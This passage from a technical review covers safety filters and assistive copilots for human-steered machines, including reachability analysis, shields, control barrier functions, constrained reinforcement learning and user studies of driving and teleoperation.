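The filter has to check the state that a command will produce, because a check of the current state can come too late. Suppose the filter checks V for the current state every tenth of a second. At 0.1 seconds the cart can still stop, so the filter passes +1 again. By 0.2 seconds it can't, and even with full braking it hits the wall at about 1 m/s. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a simulated rocket landing. The filter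 was supposed to make the rocket reach a pad within one second, but small switching delays left it slightly outside.

The override is also abrupt, because the safest command usually pushes the motors to their limits. Borquez and colleagues describe two gentler versions. One waits until V = 0, then picks the command nearest to the original that keeps V from getting worse. The other uses V as a barrier function and starts correcting earlier, at a rate that depends on κ. They prove that this condition always has a solution for any κ if V is smooth. *Safety with Agency* also combines reachability with a barrier condition in its racing filter.

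In the rocket simulation, the total cost, which combined control effort and distance from the pad, fell as κ rose to about 1 and then increased slightly. Waiting as long as possible to correct the rocket didn't minimize this cost, because with a high κ the rocket followed its original controller almost to the edge of the set and then needed high-cost corrections.

#### Why the grid runs out

The standard method stores V at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per dimension, the cart needs 10,000 values. Five dimensions need 10 billion, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and six need 4 terabytes. A drone with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ values. In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit below five dimensions. Borquez and colleagues judged grids unsuitable for their six-dimensional rocket and instead trained a neural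 network to approximate V, which took about two hours on one graphics card. Only the advance calculation is difficult, since, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, using V once it exists takes little computation.

Learning V from sampled experience raises another problem. The safety Bellman equation has false solutions: if every margin is above −100, a function equal to −100 everywhere also satisfies it. Starting from V = g avoids them, but a learning program that updates states in a haphazard order may not. The usual remedy introduces a discount ρ slightly below 1:

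V(x) = (1 − ρ) · g(x) + ρ · (the smaller of g(x) and the best V(next state))

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets ρ as the probability that the episode continues. The discounted equation has exactly one solution, which approaches the true V as ρ approaches 1. When ρ is below 1, this solution overstates safety because it mixes in the present margin, which is never worse than the worst margin to come. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that keeps the boundary of the safe set in the right place.

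### Shields

A *shield* replaces the continuous state space with a finite model, so a computer can check every case. Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of events. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, where they used shields to protect learning programs from their own mistakes.

The designer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For the cart, the rule is just G(*d* ≥ 0). Alshiekh and colleagues give a richer example, a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inflow valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Part of that rule reads

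G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

which means that whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. A set of permitted water levels can't express this, because whether the valve may move depends on when it last moved.

The computer combines the rule and the model into a game. One player chooses the machine's actions and the other chooses everything the machine doesn't control, such as how much water people draw from the tank. The computer removes every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the second player can force the machine into a removed state, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to remove. The machine can obey the rule for ever from any remaining state. The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second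 could bring the level to 99.

#### A cart on a grid

Suppose the cart moves in whole cells and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the pilot can brake (speed falls by 1), coast or accelerate (speed rises by 1), and the cart then moves forward by the new speed. The cart must never enter the wall.

The calculation first removes the states in which even braking causes an immediate crash. These are speed 2 with no free cells ahead, and speed 3 with zero or one. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to speed 2 with none. The third round removes nothing, so the calculation ends. The shield allows any command that leads to a remaining state.

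| Speed | No safe command | Brake only | Brake or coast | Any command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0 free cells | 1–2 | 3 or more |
| 2 | 0 | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| 3 (top speed) | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6 or more | not applicable |

The shield blocks a command to accelerate when the cart is at speed 2 with three free cells ahead. Accelerating wouldn't cause a crash on that step, but the cart would end the step at the wall's edge, moving at speed 3 with no room to brake.

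Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A *preemptive* shield limits the options before the decision to safe actions, here "brake" and "coast". A *post-posed* shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one after the decision. A preemptive shield would suit a person choosing from a menu, but a joystick needs a post-posed shield because the person can push it anywhere. The basic post-posed shield may substitute any safe action, even one far from what the person wanted. But it can also take a ranked list and use the first safe entry, so a designer could rank the actions by closeness to the person's command.

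Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. They tested shields on learning programs, not human pilots. In one test, a robot had to visit regions of a 9-by-9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In a second, it shared a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first test and 0.6 seconds for the second, and only the robots without shields broke the rules. In a driving simulation, a learning program without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while one with a shield never crashed.

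These models were small. For a real robot, each cell of the model stands for many continuous states, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe from all of them. Larger cells therefore make the shield block more actions, while with smaller cells the number of cells grows as quickly as in a reachability grid.

#### When no action is perfectly safe

If the floor is slippery, every action may carry some risk, and a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe could block them all. A *probabilistic shield* instead compares the risks of the available actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the shield blocks an action if its probability of leading to a violation is too far above that of the safest available action.

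If a shield repeatedly permits an action with a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in a hundred independent repetitions is 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that standard probabilistic shields don't keep the overall risk below a chosen limit. It also proves that no shield can guarantee such a limit while permitting every behaviour that meets it. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a shortcut that carries an 8% risk, and the overall limit is 5%. Using the shortcut in only one of the rooms gives an overall risk of 4%, but using it in both gives 8%. The shield must therefore block at least one shortcut, even if the pilot would have used only that one and stayed within the limit.

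A shield also needs a rule for states where every action is too risky. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield normally allows actions that leave a high enough probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. If no action qualifies, it allows only the safest action and those nearly as safe.

### Predictive filters

A *predictive filter* plans at each step instead of computing a large safe set in advance. It looks for a sequence of future commands, the *backup plan*, that starts as close as possible to the pilot's command, breaks no limit and ends in a small set known to be safe. For the cart, that small set could be all the states in which it is stationary in front of the wall. If a plan can start with the pilot's exact command, the filter passes that command through. Otherwise, it sends the first command of the closest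 plan it found.

With steps of 0.1 seconds, the filter passes the pilot's first +1 because full braking afterwards would still stop the cart in time. A second +1 wouldn't leave enough room to stop, so the filter changes it to about −0.08. From then on, the filter allows only full braking. Schoellig and colleagues explain that once a first plan exists, there is always a plan at later steps, because the machine can carry out the rest of the previous plan and then stay in the final safe set. The machine can also fall back on the previous plan if the solver is too slow or fails.

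The method calculates at every step instead of in advance. The plan must be long enough to reach the final set, which takes about two seconds for the cart. With a one-second plan, the filter could approve speeds only up to about 2 m/s. For a machine with nonlinear dynamics, finding the best plan is also a hard optimisation problem. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) nevertheless presents a real-time version for autonomous and assisted car racing, which can check commands from any driver or program.

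*Model predictive shielding* avoids the search by fixing the backup in advance, such as "brake fully". The filter simulates what would happen if the machine carried out the pilot's command and then switched to the backup. The command passes if the simulation stays safe; otherwise, the backup takes over. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two related methods, backup barrier functions and a system called gatekeeper, by identifying the states in which each does not intervene.

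### When the program has no solution

Even with a correct model, a barrier filter is only as good as its formula. Suppose an engineer uses a driver's rule of thumb and keeps the cart at least one second's travel from the wall, so that h = *d* − *v*. Ames and colleagues describe a similar barrier for adaptive cruise control, where a car must keep a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front. The cart's condition becomes

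*a* ≤ κ(*d* − *v*) − *v*

With κ = 1, when the cart is 5 metres from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, the limit on its acceleration is 1 − 4 = −3 m/s². The cart can't brake harder than 2 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the cart a metre from the wall.

Doubling κ would fix this state, but not the edge of the set. At 4 metres and 4 m/s, h is zero and the limit is −4 for every κ. A two-second rule works up to 4 m/s, because the cart needs to brake at only *v*/2 at the edge of its set. But it requires 8 metres at that speed, twice the real stopping distance. Hand-made sets often either require more than the motors can do or exclude many safe states.

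Several correct barriers can also conflict. The cart might have to brake at 1.5 or more to avoid the wall, but at 1 or less to avoid being hit by a vehicle close behind. In *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems*, Notomista and Cai (2021) combine two conditions on a robot that a person steers remotely. One keeps the robot in a safe region, and the other stops it from giving out more energy than it takes in, which helps keep remote control stable. They prove that the robot meets both conditions if the program always has a solution, but the proof doesn't establish that a solution always exists.

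Engineers can check for a solution before the machine runs. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study machines with linear dynamics, including the cart, in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Barriers that act along the same direction of the command each set an upper or lower limit on the command in that direction, and the motors set limits too. If the directions are independent and the motors can meet each limit separately, a solution exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper limit in the same direction. Their method finds the smallest rates that guarantee a solution throughout a region, or shows that no rates can, as is the case for the one-second rule.

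A barrier can also include the motors' limits from the start. Ames and colleagues describe a method in which the engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defines *h* as the smallest margin the machine would have during it. The program then always has a solution inside the resulting set, because the manoeuvre satisfies the condition. Full braking gives the cart its exact safe set. Braking at only 1 m/s² gives *h* = *d* − *v*²/2, which is valid but again requires 8 metres at 4 m/s.

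Knoedler and colleagues compute such a barrier while the robot is moving, by simulating the manoeuvre from its current state. The simplest version takes the smallest margin among the simulated time steps. The filter also requires the slope of that margin with respect to speed, but they found that the calculated slope is wrong and jumps as the speed changes, because the closest approach is always placed on a whole time step. Fitting a smooth curve through the simulated margins largely solves the problem, and they used the method on a real quadcopter.

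In *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy*, He, Ghasemi and colleagues (2021) consider a robot arm that a person physically pushes. They compute each barrier together with a controller that keeps the arm inside it, despite any push up to a set strength and without exceeding the motors' limits. Each barrier covers only a small region, so they link many overlapping regions into a chain that leads to the person's likely goal. They tested the method on a simulated two-link arm.

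To get larger safe sets, engineers can use an optimiser to find the formula. If the dynamics are polynomial, *sum-of-squares programming* searches for a polynomial h that provably satisfies the barrier condition, and it can also try to maximise the safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* instead builds h from precomputed safe sets.

If the program might still fail, a designer can add *slack*, an amount by which the filter may break the condition, subject to a heavy penalty. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, a heavy enough penalty makes the filter break the condition only when it can't be satisfied. The machine then always receives a command, but its safety isn't guaranteed when the filter breaks the condition. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements for a safety filter,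 along with up-to-date estimates of the machine's state.

### Getting stuck and losing balance

A filter can satisfy its condition at every moment and still stop the machine from doing its job. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar. At the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points into it, which here is the whole command, so the robot stops for good. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that such unwanted resting points can appear even if the original controller always reaches its goal. The filtered machine can also circle for ever or drift away without limit.

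This deadlock matters less when a person is steering. The filter does not change sideways commands at the pillar, so a pilot who sees the robot stop can steer around the pillar. An autonomous controller needs another way out of the deadlock. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement that the machine settle near a target or a planned path, and demonstrates it in a driver-assistance scenario. Such a requirement suits lane keeping, where the path is known, better than open-ended steering, where only the pilot knows the destination.

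Filters can also disturb parts of the state that the barrier doesn't depend on. For example, if a wheeled robot is balancing a pole and its barrier depends only on the distance from the wheels to a wall, the filter may override the wheel movements that keep the pole upright. The robot then avoids the wall but drops the pole. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can make such *internal states* grow without limit even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter.

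A barrier condition sets a minimum, so a controller may do more than it requires to move away from the edge, but never less. Choi and colleagues' remedy therefore starts by testing whether inputs that push only in this direction can keep the remaining states stable. If they can, and some further requirements hold, such as a large enough barrier rate in one of their theorems, the whole state stays bounded. They advise designers to do this test before using a barrier and to stabilise the internal states alongside it.

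## Residual copilots trained to satisfy a constraint

A residual copilot is a neural network that learns by trial and error in simulation to correct a human's commands. Unlike most safety filters, it needs no model of the machine and no safe set found in advance. Schaff and Walter proposed this approach for machines whose dynamics are unknown or harder to learn than the task itself.

### The smallest correction that keeps the score up

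The machine executes u + c, where u is the pilot's command and c is the network's correction. The network computes c from both the state and u, so two pilots in the same state can get different corrections. At 5 metres and 4 m/s, the cart needs constant braking of at least 1.6 m/s². A pilot who commands +1 therefore needs a correction of −2.6, while a pilot already braking at 1.8 needs none.

The method adapts *residual policy learning*, in which a network learns to correct an imperfect hand-written controller. Schaff and Walter replace that controller with a human. In Lunar Lander, their goal-independent reward penalises crashing and flying out of bounds, slightly penalises burning fuel, and favours flying slowly and upright. The *return*, J, is the total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes.

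A car that cancels every command never hits anything, so a high return alone would not make a good copilot. Schaff and Walter therefore also keep the corrections small:

minimise the average of ‖c‖, subject to J ≥ J_min

This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for the next state and a reward to maximise. The constrained version also limits the expected totals of other quantities. Most safety research maximises performance subject to a limit on accidents. Here, training optimises the size of the correction, and the pilot is responsible for performance.

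### Turning the constraint into a training signal

Reinforcement learning improves one number at a time, so the constraint has to become part of that number. The standard tool is the *Lagrangian*:

L = average of ‖c‖ + λ · (J_min − J)

The *multiplier* λ is zero or more. Training adjusts the copilot to reduce L and λ to increase it. If the return is too low, the bracket is positive and increasing λ raises L without limit. If the return is high enough, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is largest when λ is zero, which leaves only the average correction. The copilot with the lowest L under the worst-case λ therefore meets the constraint with the smallest average correction.

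Schaff and Walter's training loop repeats five steps:

1. A surrogate pilot gives a command u for the current state.
2. The network draws a correction c, and the simulator applies u + c.
3. The program records the reward and the size of the correction, then returns to step 1 until it has a batch of experience.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of two terms. The average correction has weight 1/(1 + λ), and a loss that favours higher returns has weight λ/(1 + λ).
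5. It raises λ if the return was below J_min and lowers it otherwise.

The weights in step 4 add up to one, so λ changes the balance between the two aims without making the updates larger. At λ = 1 the two aims count equally, and at λ = 9 the return has 90% of the weight. λ is not used after training ends.

The loop ran for 100 million steps. At fifty commands a second, a human pilot would have to fly for more than three weeks without a break, so the method needs a surrogate. For the first 100,000 steps, the copilot made no corrections while the network learned to predict how well the surrogate would do alone.

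### How an average tolerates accidents

Suppose a crash has a cost of 100, everything else has a cost of 0, and the average cost per episode may be at most 1. The copilot may then crash in up to 1% of episodes, and the constraint doesn't limit which ones.

The cart shows why the crashes may all fall on one type of pilot. Let every episode start 5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s. In 99% of episodes the pilot coasts, so avoiding the wall takes a correction of 1.6. In the other 1% the pilot holds +2, which takes a correction of 3.6. A crash adds 100λ to L, so preventing it lowers L only if the correction is smaller than 100λ. Let each update of λ add 0.0001 times the excess cost, and let the copilot adapt fully between updates:

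- At λ = 0, crashes carry no weight. The copilot does nothing, every cart crashes, and the average cost is 99 above the limit.
- At λ = 0.0099, a crash weighs 0.99, which is still less than either correction. Nothing changes.
- At λ = 0.0198, a crash weighs 1.98. The copilot now corrects the coasting pilots but not those who hold +2. The average cost is exactly 1, so λ stops changing.

Every pilot who holds +2 now hits the wall every time, yet the copilot satisfies its constraint. It is also the best copilot by the stated objective, because its average correction is 1.584, compared with 1.604 if it let the same number of coasting pilots crash instead and 1.62 if it saved everyone. Minimising corrections concentrates the permitted crashes on the pilots who need the most help. If 2% of pilots held +2, the copilot could meet the limit by correcting half of them at random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement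 Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that meeting such limits exactly can require this kind of randomisation.

A real network would not sort pilots this neatly, but a constraint on average cost does permit some episodes to exceed the limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how far the worst episodes can exceed the average when programs steer simulated robots past hazards without a human pilot. Each episode had a cost budget of 25. One training method kept the average cost at 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

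Three other methods earned about nine times that method's return on the same task, but their average costs were 47 to 52, about twice the budget. Two of them used a Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming explain that, with neural networks, the Lagrangian is only a way to search for a solution and does not guarantee that even the average cost will stay within budget. They also tried stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes. Where hazards were crowded, the return collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. Several methods succeeded in some simulated running tasks, where episodes could easily be both safe and productive.

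Schaff and Walter's constraint on the score is looser than a limit on crashes in two further ways, so setting J_min does not set a crash rate. First, the return is discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by ρᵗ, with ρ slightly below 1. If ρ were 0.99, a crash after 300 steps would count about 5% as much as an immediate one. Second, the return combines crash penalties with terms for slow, level flight, so smooth flying in most episodes can partly offset crashes in others.

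### Copilots that met unfamiliar pilots

The constraint averages over the pilots used in training. In 2020, Schaff and Walter tested how much the choice of pilots matters by training copilots on three kinds of surrogate pilot and pairing each copilot with every kind. The first two were a laggy pilot and a noisy pilot, like those in the 2023 diffusion tests. The laggy pilot repeated its previous command with probability 0.8, and the noisy pilot gave a random command half the time. The third kind was a set of networks that imitated nine novices, including their mistakes, with occasional random switches between novices.

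The table gives success and crash rates in Lunar Lander over 1,000 episodes per pair.

| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot trained on laggy pilot | Copilot trained on noisy pilot | Copilot trained on imitated novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 38.9% / 56.7% | 55.2% / 39.7% | 82.8% / 7.3% | 62.4% / 29.3% |
| Noisy | 19.9% / 79.4% | 49.3% / 49.5% | 86.6% / 3.6% | 60.2% / 16.1% |
| Imitated novices | 0.3% / 99.6% | 0.9% / 98.8% | 14.7% / 48.1% | 0.3% / 1.5% |

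The imitated novices crashed almost every time they flew alone. The copilot trained on the noisy pilot halved their crash rate, and the one trained on the novices cut it to 1.5%. But they still almost never landed on the pad, because the constraint does not require progress toward a goal. The copilot trained on the novices was much less safe with pilots it had not trained on. It crashed in 16% of episodes with the noisy pilot and 29% with the laggy one, although both fly far better alone than the novices do.

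Training on all three surrogates together did not solve the problem. It helped the laggy and noisy pilots slightly, but it significantly raised the novices' crash rate. Averaging over pilots allows gains for some to offset losses for others, though the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

In a second task, the pilot had to fly a simulated drone to a floating target. The copilot trained on the laggy pilot reduced that pilot's crashes from 23.4% to 0.8%, but also reduced the pilot's success rate from 68% to 6%. Schaff and Walter describe this copilot as a strong stabilising force. Minimising the corrections did not prevent the drop in success, because it only affected the choice among copilots that met the threshold. The score favoured slow, level flight, which makes it harder to reach a target.

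Sixteen people flew Lunar Lander with the copilot trained on imitated novices and with a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. With the copilot, they succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for the imitated novices in simulation. This is probably because people could practise with the copilot and adapt to it, whereas the imitations kept repeating habits recorded in unassisted flights. Without retraining, the copilot also helped people reach points in the air.

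With the drone, the gains were less consistent. Of 16 participants, 11 crashed significantly less often with the copilot and 7 reached the target significantly more often. The copilot often steadied the drone by overriding commands, so more flights ran out of time.

### A surrogate built from five minutes of recordings

Imitation networks need a lot of data and can behave erratically when a copilot pushes the robot into positions missing from the recordings. In 2026, Sha and colleagues replaced them with a *nearest-neighbour* surrogate pilot, made from less than five minutes of real remote control per task. It finds the recorded moments when the gripper's position, orientation and opening were most similar to its current state. It then picks one at random, favouring the closest matches, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands. Bursts of noise add variety, but the surrogate can otherwise only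 give commands that a person once gave.

Their copilot is residual but has no threshold to meet. It earns 30 points for completing the task and loses 50 for failing or running out of time. It also receives smaller penalties for contact force, gripper tilt and the size of its corrections. The last penalty has a fixed weight, which amounts to choosing λ by hand and never checking whether a constraint holds.

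Sixteen people then each did one task with a real arm. Twelve novices meshed gears or inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Compared with direct control, the copilot raised success rates in all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading. Participants knew which mode they were using, and this may have influenced their ratings more than their success.

Sha and colleagues compared their copilot with *guided diffusion* only in simulation. Guided diffusion uses the pilot's command to steer the denoising, whereas partial diffusion starts from the command. One version learned from 2,000 successful runs, the other from the short human recordings. The table gives average progress in nut threading over 1,000 trials, where 100% means the nut is fully tightened.

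| Copilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Expert pilot | Imitation pilot | Nearest-neighbour pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 24% | 61% | 3% | 16% |
| Guided diffusion, successful runs | 24% | 25% | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Guided diffusion, human recordings | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Residual, trained on imitation pilot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Residual, trained on nearest-neighbour pilot | 65% | 69% | 74% | 21% | 81% |

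The residual copilot trained on the nearest-neighbour pilot was far ahead with four of the five pilots. With the imitation pilot, the better diffusion copilot led by 34% to 21%. That copilot also led in peg insertion, by 89% to 83%. The two residual copilots were trained the same way except for the surrogate pilot. The one trained on the imitation pilot made almost no progress with any pilot, including the one it had trained with, so whether the method worked depended on the surrogate.

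Surprisingly, the expert pilot did worse with guided diffusion than alone. It is itself a diffusion model, trained on the same 2,000 runs as the better diffusion copilot. Its progress was 61% alone but fell to 28% when its commands guided that copilot. Sha and colleagues conclude that guidance can push actions away from those that work.

The comparison favours the residual copilot in some respects. Its reward included a bonus for success, whereas the diffusion copilots learned only from demonstrations. The residual copilots also generated the 2,000 successful runs used to train the expert pilot and its laggy and noisy versions, so these pilots may have moved in ways that suited the residual copilot.

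Progress is also a rough measure. In peg insertion, it is calculated from the remaining distance to the final position as a share of 15 centimetres, so a peg at 90% progress can still be 1.5 centimetres away. In nut threading, a nut with more than 90 degrees left to turn counts as no progress.

None of these numbers measures safety, since the table leaves out dropped parts and excessive forces. Neither kind of copilot enforces a hard constraint. On the real arm, strict limits separate from the copilot capped how far the joints could move per step and ended the trial if the force reached a threshold. Sha and colleagues also assume that people steer the same way with and without help, though they acknowledge that real users may adapt.

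### Other quantities to constrain

In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) reverse Schaff and Walter's problem and maximise the return subject to a limit on interventions. They argue that choosing a target return requires a deep understanding of the task and the user, whereas a number of interventions is easy to interpret. Their soft version adjusts a multiplier much as above. Their hard version gives the copilot a budget of interventions for each episode, and once that runs out, every command passes unchanged. The copilot therefore never exceeds the limit, which protects the pilot's control but not the machine, because the copilot can't correct a dangerous command after the budget is spent.

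*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also limits the average correction, but minimises expected failures instead of maximising a return. Its copilot learns from successful and failed recordings which movements tend to end in failure, and makes the operator's control arms resist them. Across ten real two-armed tasks, operators succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts with the copilot, compared with 360 using a system that only relayed contact forces. The formal problem strictly limits the average correction, but the training loss replaces this limit with a penalty for straying from the operator's commands.

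A designer worried about rare accidents might simply set the permitted cost to zero. The multiplier then rises after every violation and never has a reason to fall. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, cite this instability as a reason to use a different formulation. They simulate a surgical tool that moves under the sum of the operator's force and the robot's, and they constrain the worst moment of an episode instead of its total cost:

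minimise z, subject to max(worst violation, performance cost − z) ≤ 0

The violation is negative while the tool is clear of the obstacle. Because the formula takes the larger of the two terms, good performance can't compensate for a collision. But it uses expected values, so a wide clearance in some episodes could in principle offset a violation in others. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) has the stricter aim of satisfying the constraint at every step with high probability.

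Zhang and colleagues trained each copilot with either a fixed, spring-like partner or a partner that learned alongside it. Two real operators then took the partner's place for ten episodes per copilot. All the copilots trained with the fixed partner completed every episode. Of those trained with a learned partner, the two that used ordinary penalties completed nine and seven of their ten episodes. With the copilot that completed seven, the robot's force opposed the operator's almost all the time. Both copilots with the worst-moment constraint completed every episode without a collision. Two operators are too few to rank the methods, but the results again show that coordination with an artificial partner may not carry over to people.

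In this literature, a constraint described as "hard" can sometimes still be broken. In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a steering copilot with what they call a hard constraint against entering inevitable collision states. In training, this constraint is a large penalty at the end of the episode. With simulated drivers who barely reacted to an obstacle, 93.4% of runs succeeded and about one in fifteen failed. Two other learned copilots succeeded in 83.7% and 89.2% of runs.

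Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, also seek the smallest correction, as Schaff and Walter do, but compute it while the machine is running. Their controller must satisfy strict constraints at every step and ensure that a solution exists at the next. In a study with 66 people using a simulation, it improved performance, trust and the sense of control, and reduced workload, without compromising safety. It needs a model of the machine and explicit constraints, which the residual copilot was designed to avoid.

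## How filters affect the person in control

A last-resort filter leaves the pilot completely free until the last safe moment, then takes over. The pilot might still feel less in control than with a filter that intervenes more often but more gently. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al.) tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator, and drivers felt more in control with the gentler filter.

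### Rating commands instead of states

A barrier filter normally needs a model of the machine, because it has to predict how much of the safety margin each command would use up. Oh and colleagues had no such model. They used Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator that does not give other programs its equations for the car. They therefore worked with a function that rates a command u in a state x, alongside the safety value function V, which rates only the state:

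Q(x, u) = the smaller of g(x) and V(next state after u)

As before, g(x) is the present margin. Q is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it carries out u for one step and then acts as safely as possible. The highest Q available in a state is V(x). The filter looks for the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ ρ · V(x)

Here ρ is a constant, at least 0 and less than 1, and is unrelated to discounting. Each step may reduce the safety value by at most a fraction 1 − ρ.

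Take the cart at 5 metres and 4 m/s, where V = 1, with a control step of 0.1 seconds.

| Command (m/s²) | Q |
|---|---|
| +1 | 0.39 |
| −0.49 | 0.70 |
| −2 | 1.00 |

With ρ = 0.7, the filter changes the pilot's command of +1 to −0.49. With ρ = 0, it passes the command unchanged, because the cart could still stop afterwards.

Calculating these values by hand requires the cart's equations of motion, but a neural network can learn the values from experience. Each training step records which state followed which command, so the learned Q already includes the command's effect. While the car is running, the filter only has to evaluate Q for each candidate command.

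Oh and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent to a barrier condition on V. Inside the safe set, where V is nonnegative, some command always satisfies the condition, because the safest command has Q = V and V is at least ρV. The proof assumes an exact Q, which a trained network only approximates.

### Learning from near-crashes

In the racing task, failure meant leaving the track or touching another car. The networks received 133 numbers at each step, including the car's speed, tyre slip and distance from the track edge in 11 directions, as well as the curvature of the track ahead and the position of the nearest opponent. Most of the numbers covered the last four time steps, because a single step doesn't capture everything that affects the car.

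After each failure, the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, where there is little to learn about avoiding accidents. Oh and colleagues therefore started each episode with up to 25 seconds of fast driving by another program. The car then carried out random commands or the ones that Q rated most dangerous, sometimes at full throttle to imitate a driver who brakes too late. The training program started recording experience only after these preparations. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks, mostly because the simulator runs in real time and the preparations were slow.

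Training produced Q and a fallback driver, a second network meant to choose the safest command. At first, the filter searched all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's that met the condition, but errors in Q led to poor safety. The final version tests 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback's, and sends the passing command closest to the driver's. It may therefore change more than it needs to, because if a driver only has to brake but the fallback would also steer differently, the correction includes some of that steering.

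Oh and colleagues chose ρ = 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. They then tested ten values with a program driving instead of a person. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the commands more on average. A ρ of 0.7 still allows V to fall to 1% of its starting value in under half a second at the simulator's rate of 30 commands a second.

### What the drivers experienced

In the study, 29 people drove with the smooth filter, 29 with a last-resort filter and 25 with none. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their group's condition, and five more minutes without help. All participants were told that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so the groups had similar expectations. When a filter intervened, on-screen arrows showed how it was changing the steering and pedals. Both filters used the same Q network and differed only in how they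 intervened.

The smooth filter was active for 30.3% of driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the commands less. The researchers measured each change as the straight-line distance between the driver's command and the one the car received, with steering, throttle and brake each ranging from −1 to 1. The average change was 0.184 with the smooth filter and 0.305 with the last-resort filter. These averages appear to include the time when the filters were inactive. If so, the average change during an intervention was about 0.61 with the smooth filter and 1.55 with the last-resort filter.

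The table shows which differences in the middle session were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

| Measure | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | significantly less often | no significant difference |
| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
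| Felt control | no significant difference | significantly higher |
| Felt smoothness | no significant difference | significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |
| Lap time | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The smooth filter brought failures close to zero, mainly by keeping cars on the track. Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker result on collisions. First, they had not trained the filter against opponents that try to cause a crash, because a filter trained that way would never let a driver overtake. Second, unassisted drivers often overtook too fast and left the track without touching the other car, which may have kept their collision count low.

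The comparison between the two filters is more informative about how in control drivers feel, because both filters had the same information about danger and similar failure rates. Drivers felt more in control with the filter that intervened more often. How much a filter changes a command, and how suddenly, seems to matter more to them than how often it intervenes.

The evidence that the smooth filter doesn't reduce drivers' control at all is weaker. Oh and colleagues conclude that it doesn't compromise agency compared with unassisted driving, but the unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness. With 25 to 29 people per group, the study could have missed a modest reduction.

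Drivers also rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than unassisted drivers rated the "AI assistant" they did not have. This result deserves little weight because each rating combined answers to two oppositely worded statements, and for predictability those answers were barely consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that researchers usually want above 0.7, was 0.175 for predictability and 0.716 for felt control.

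### When people are already safe

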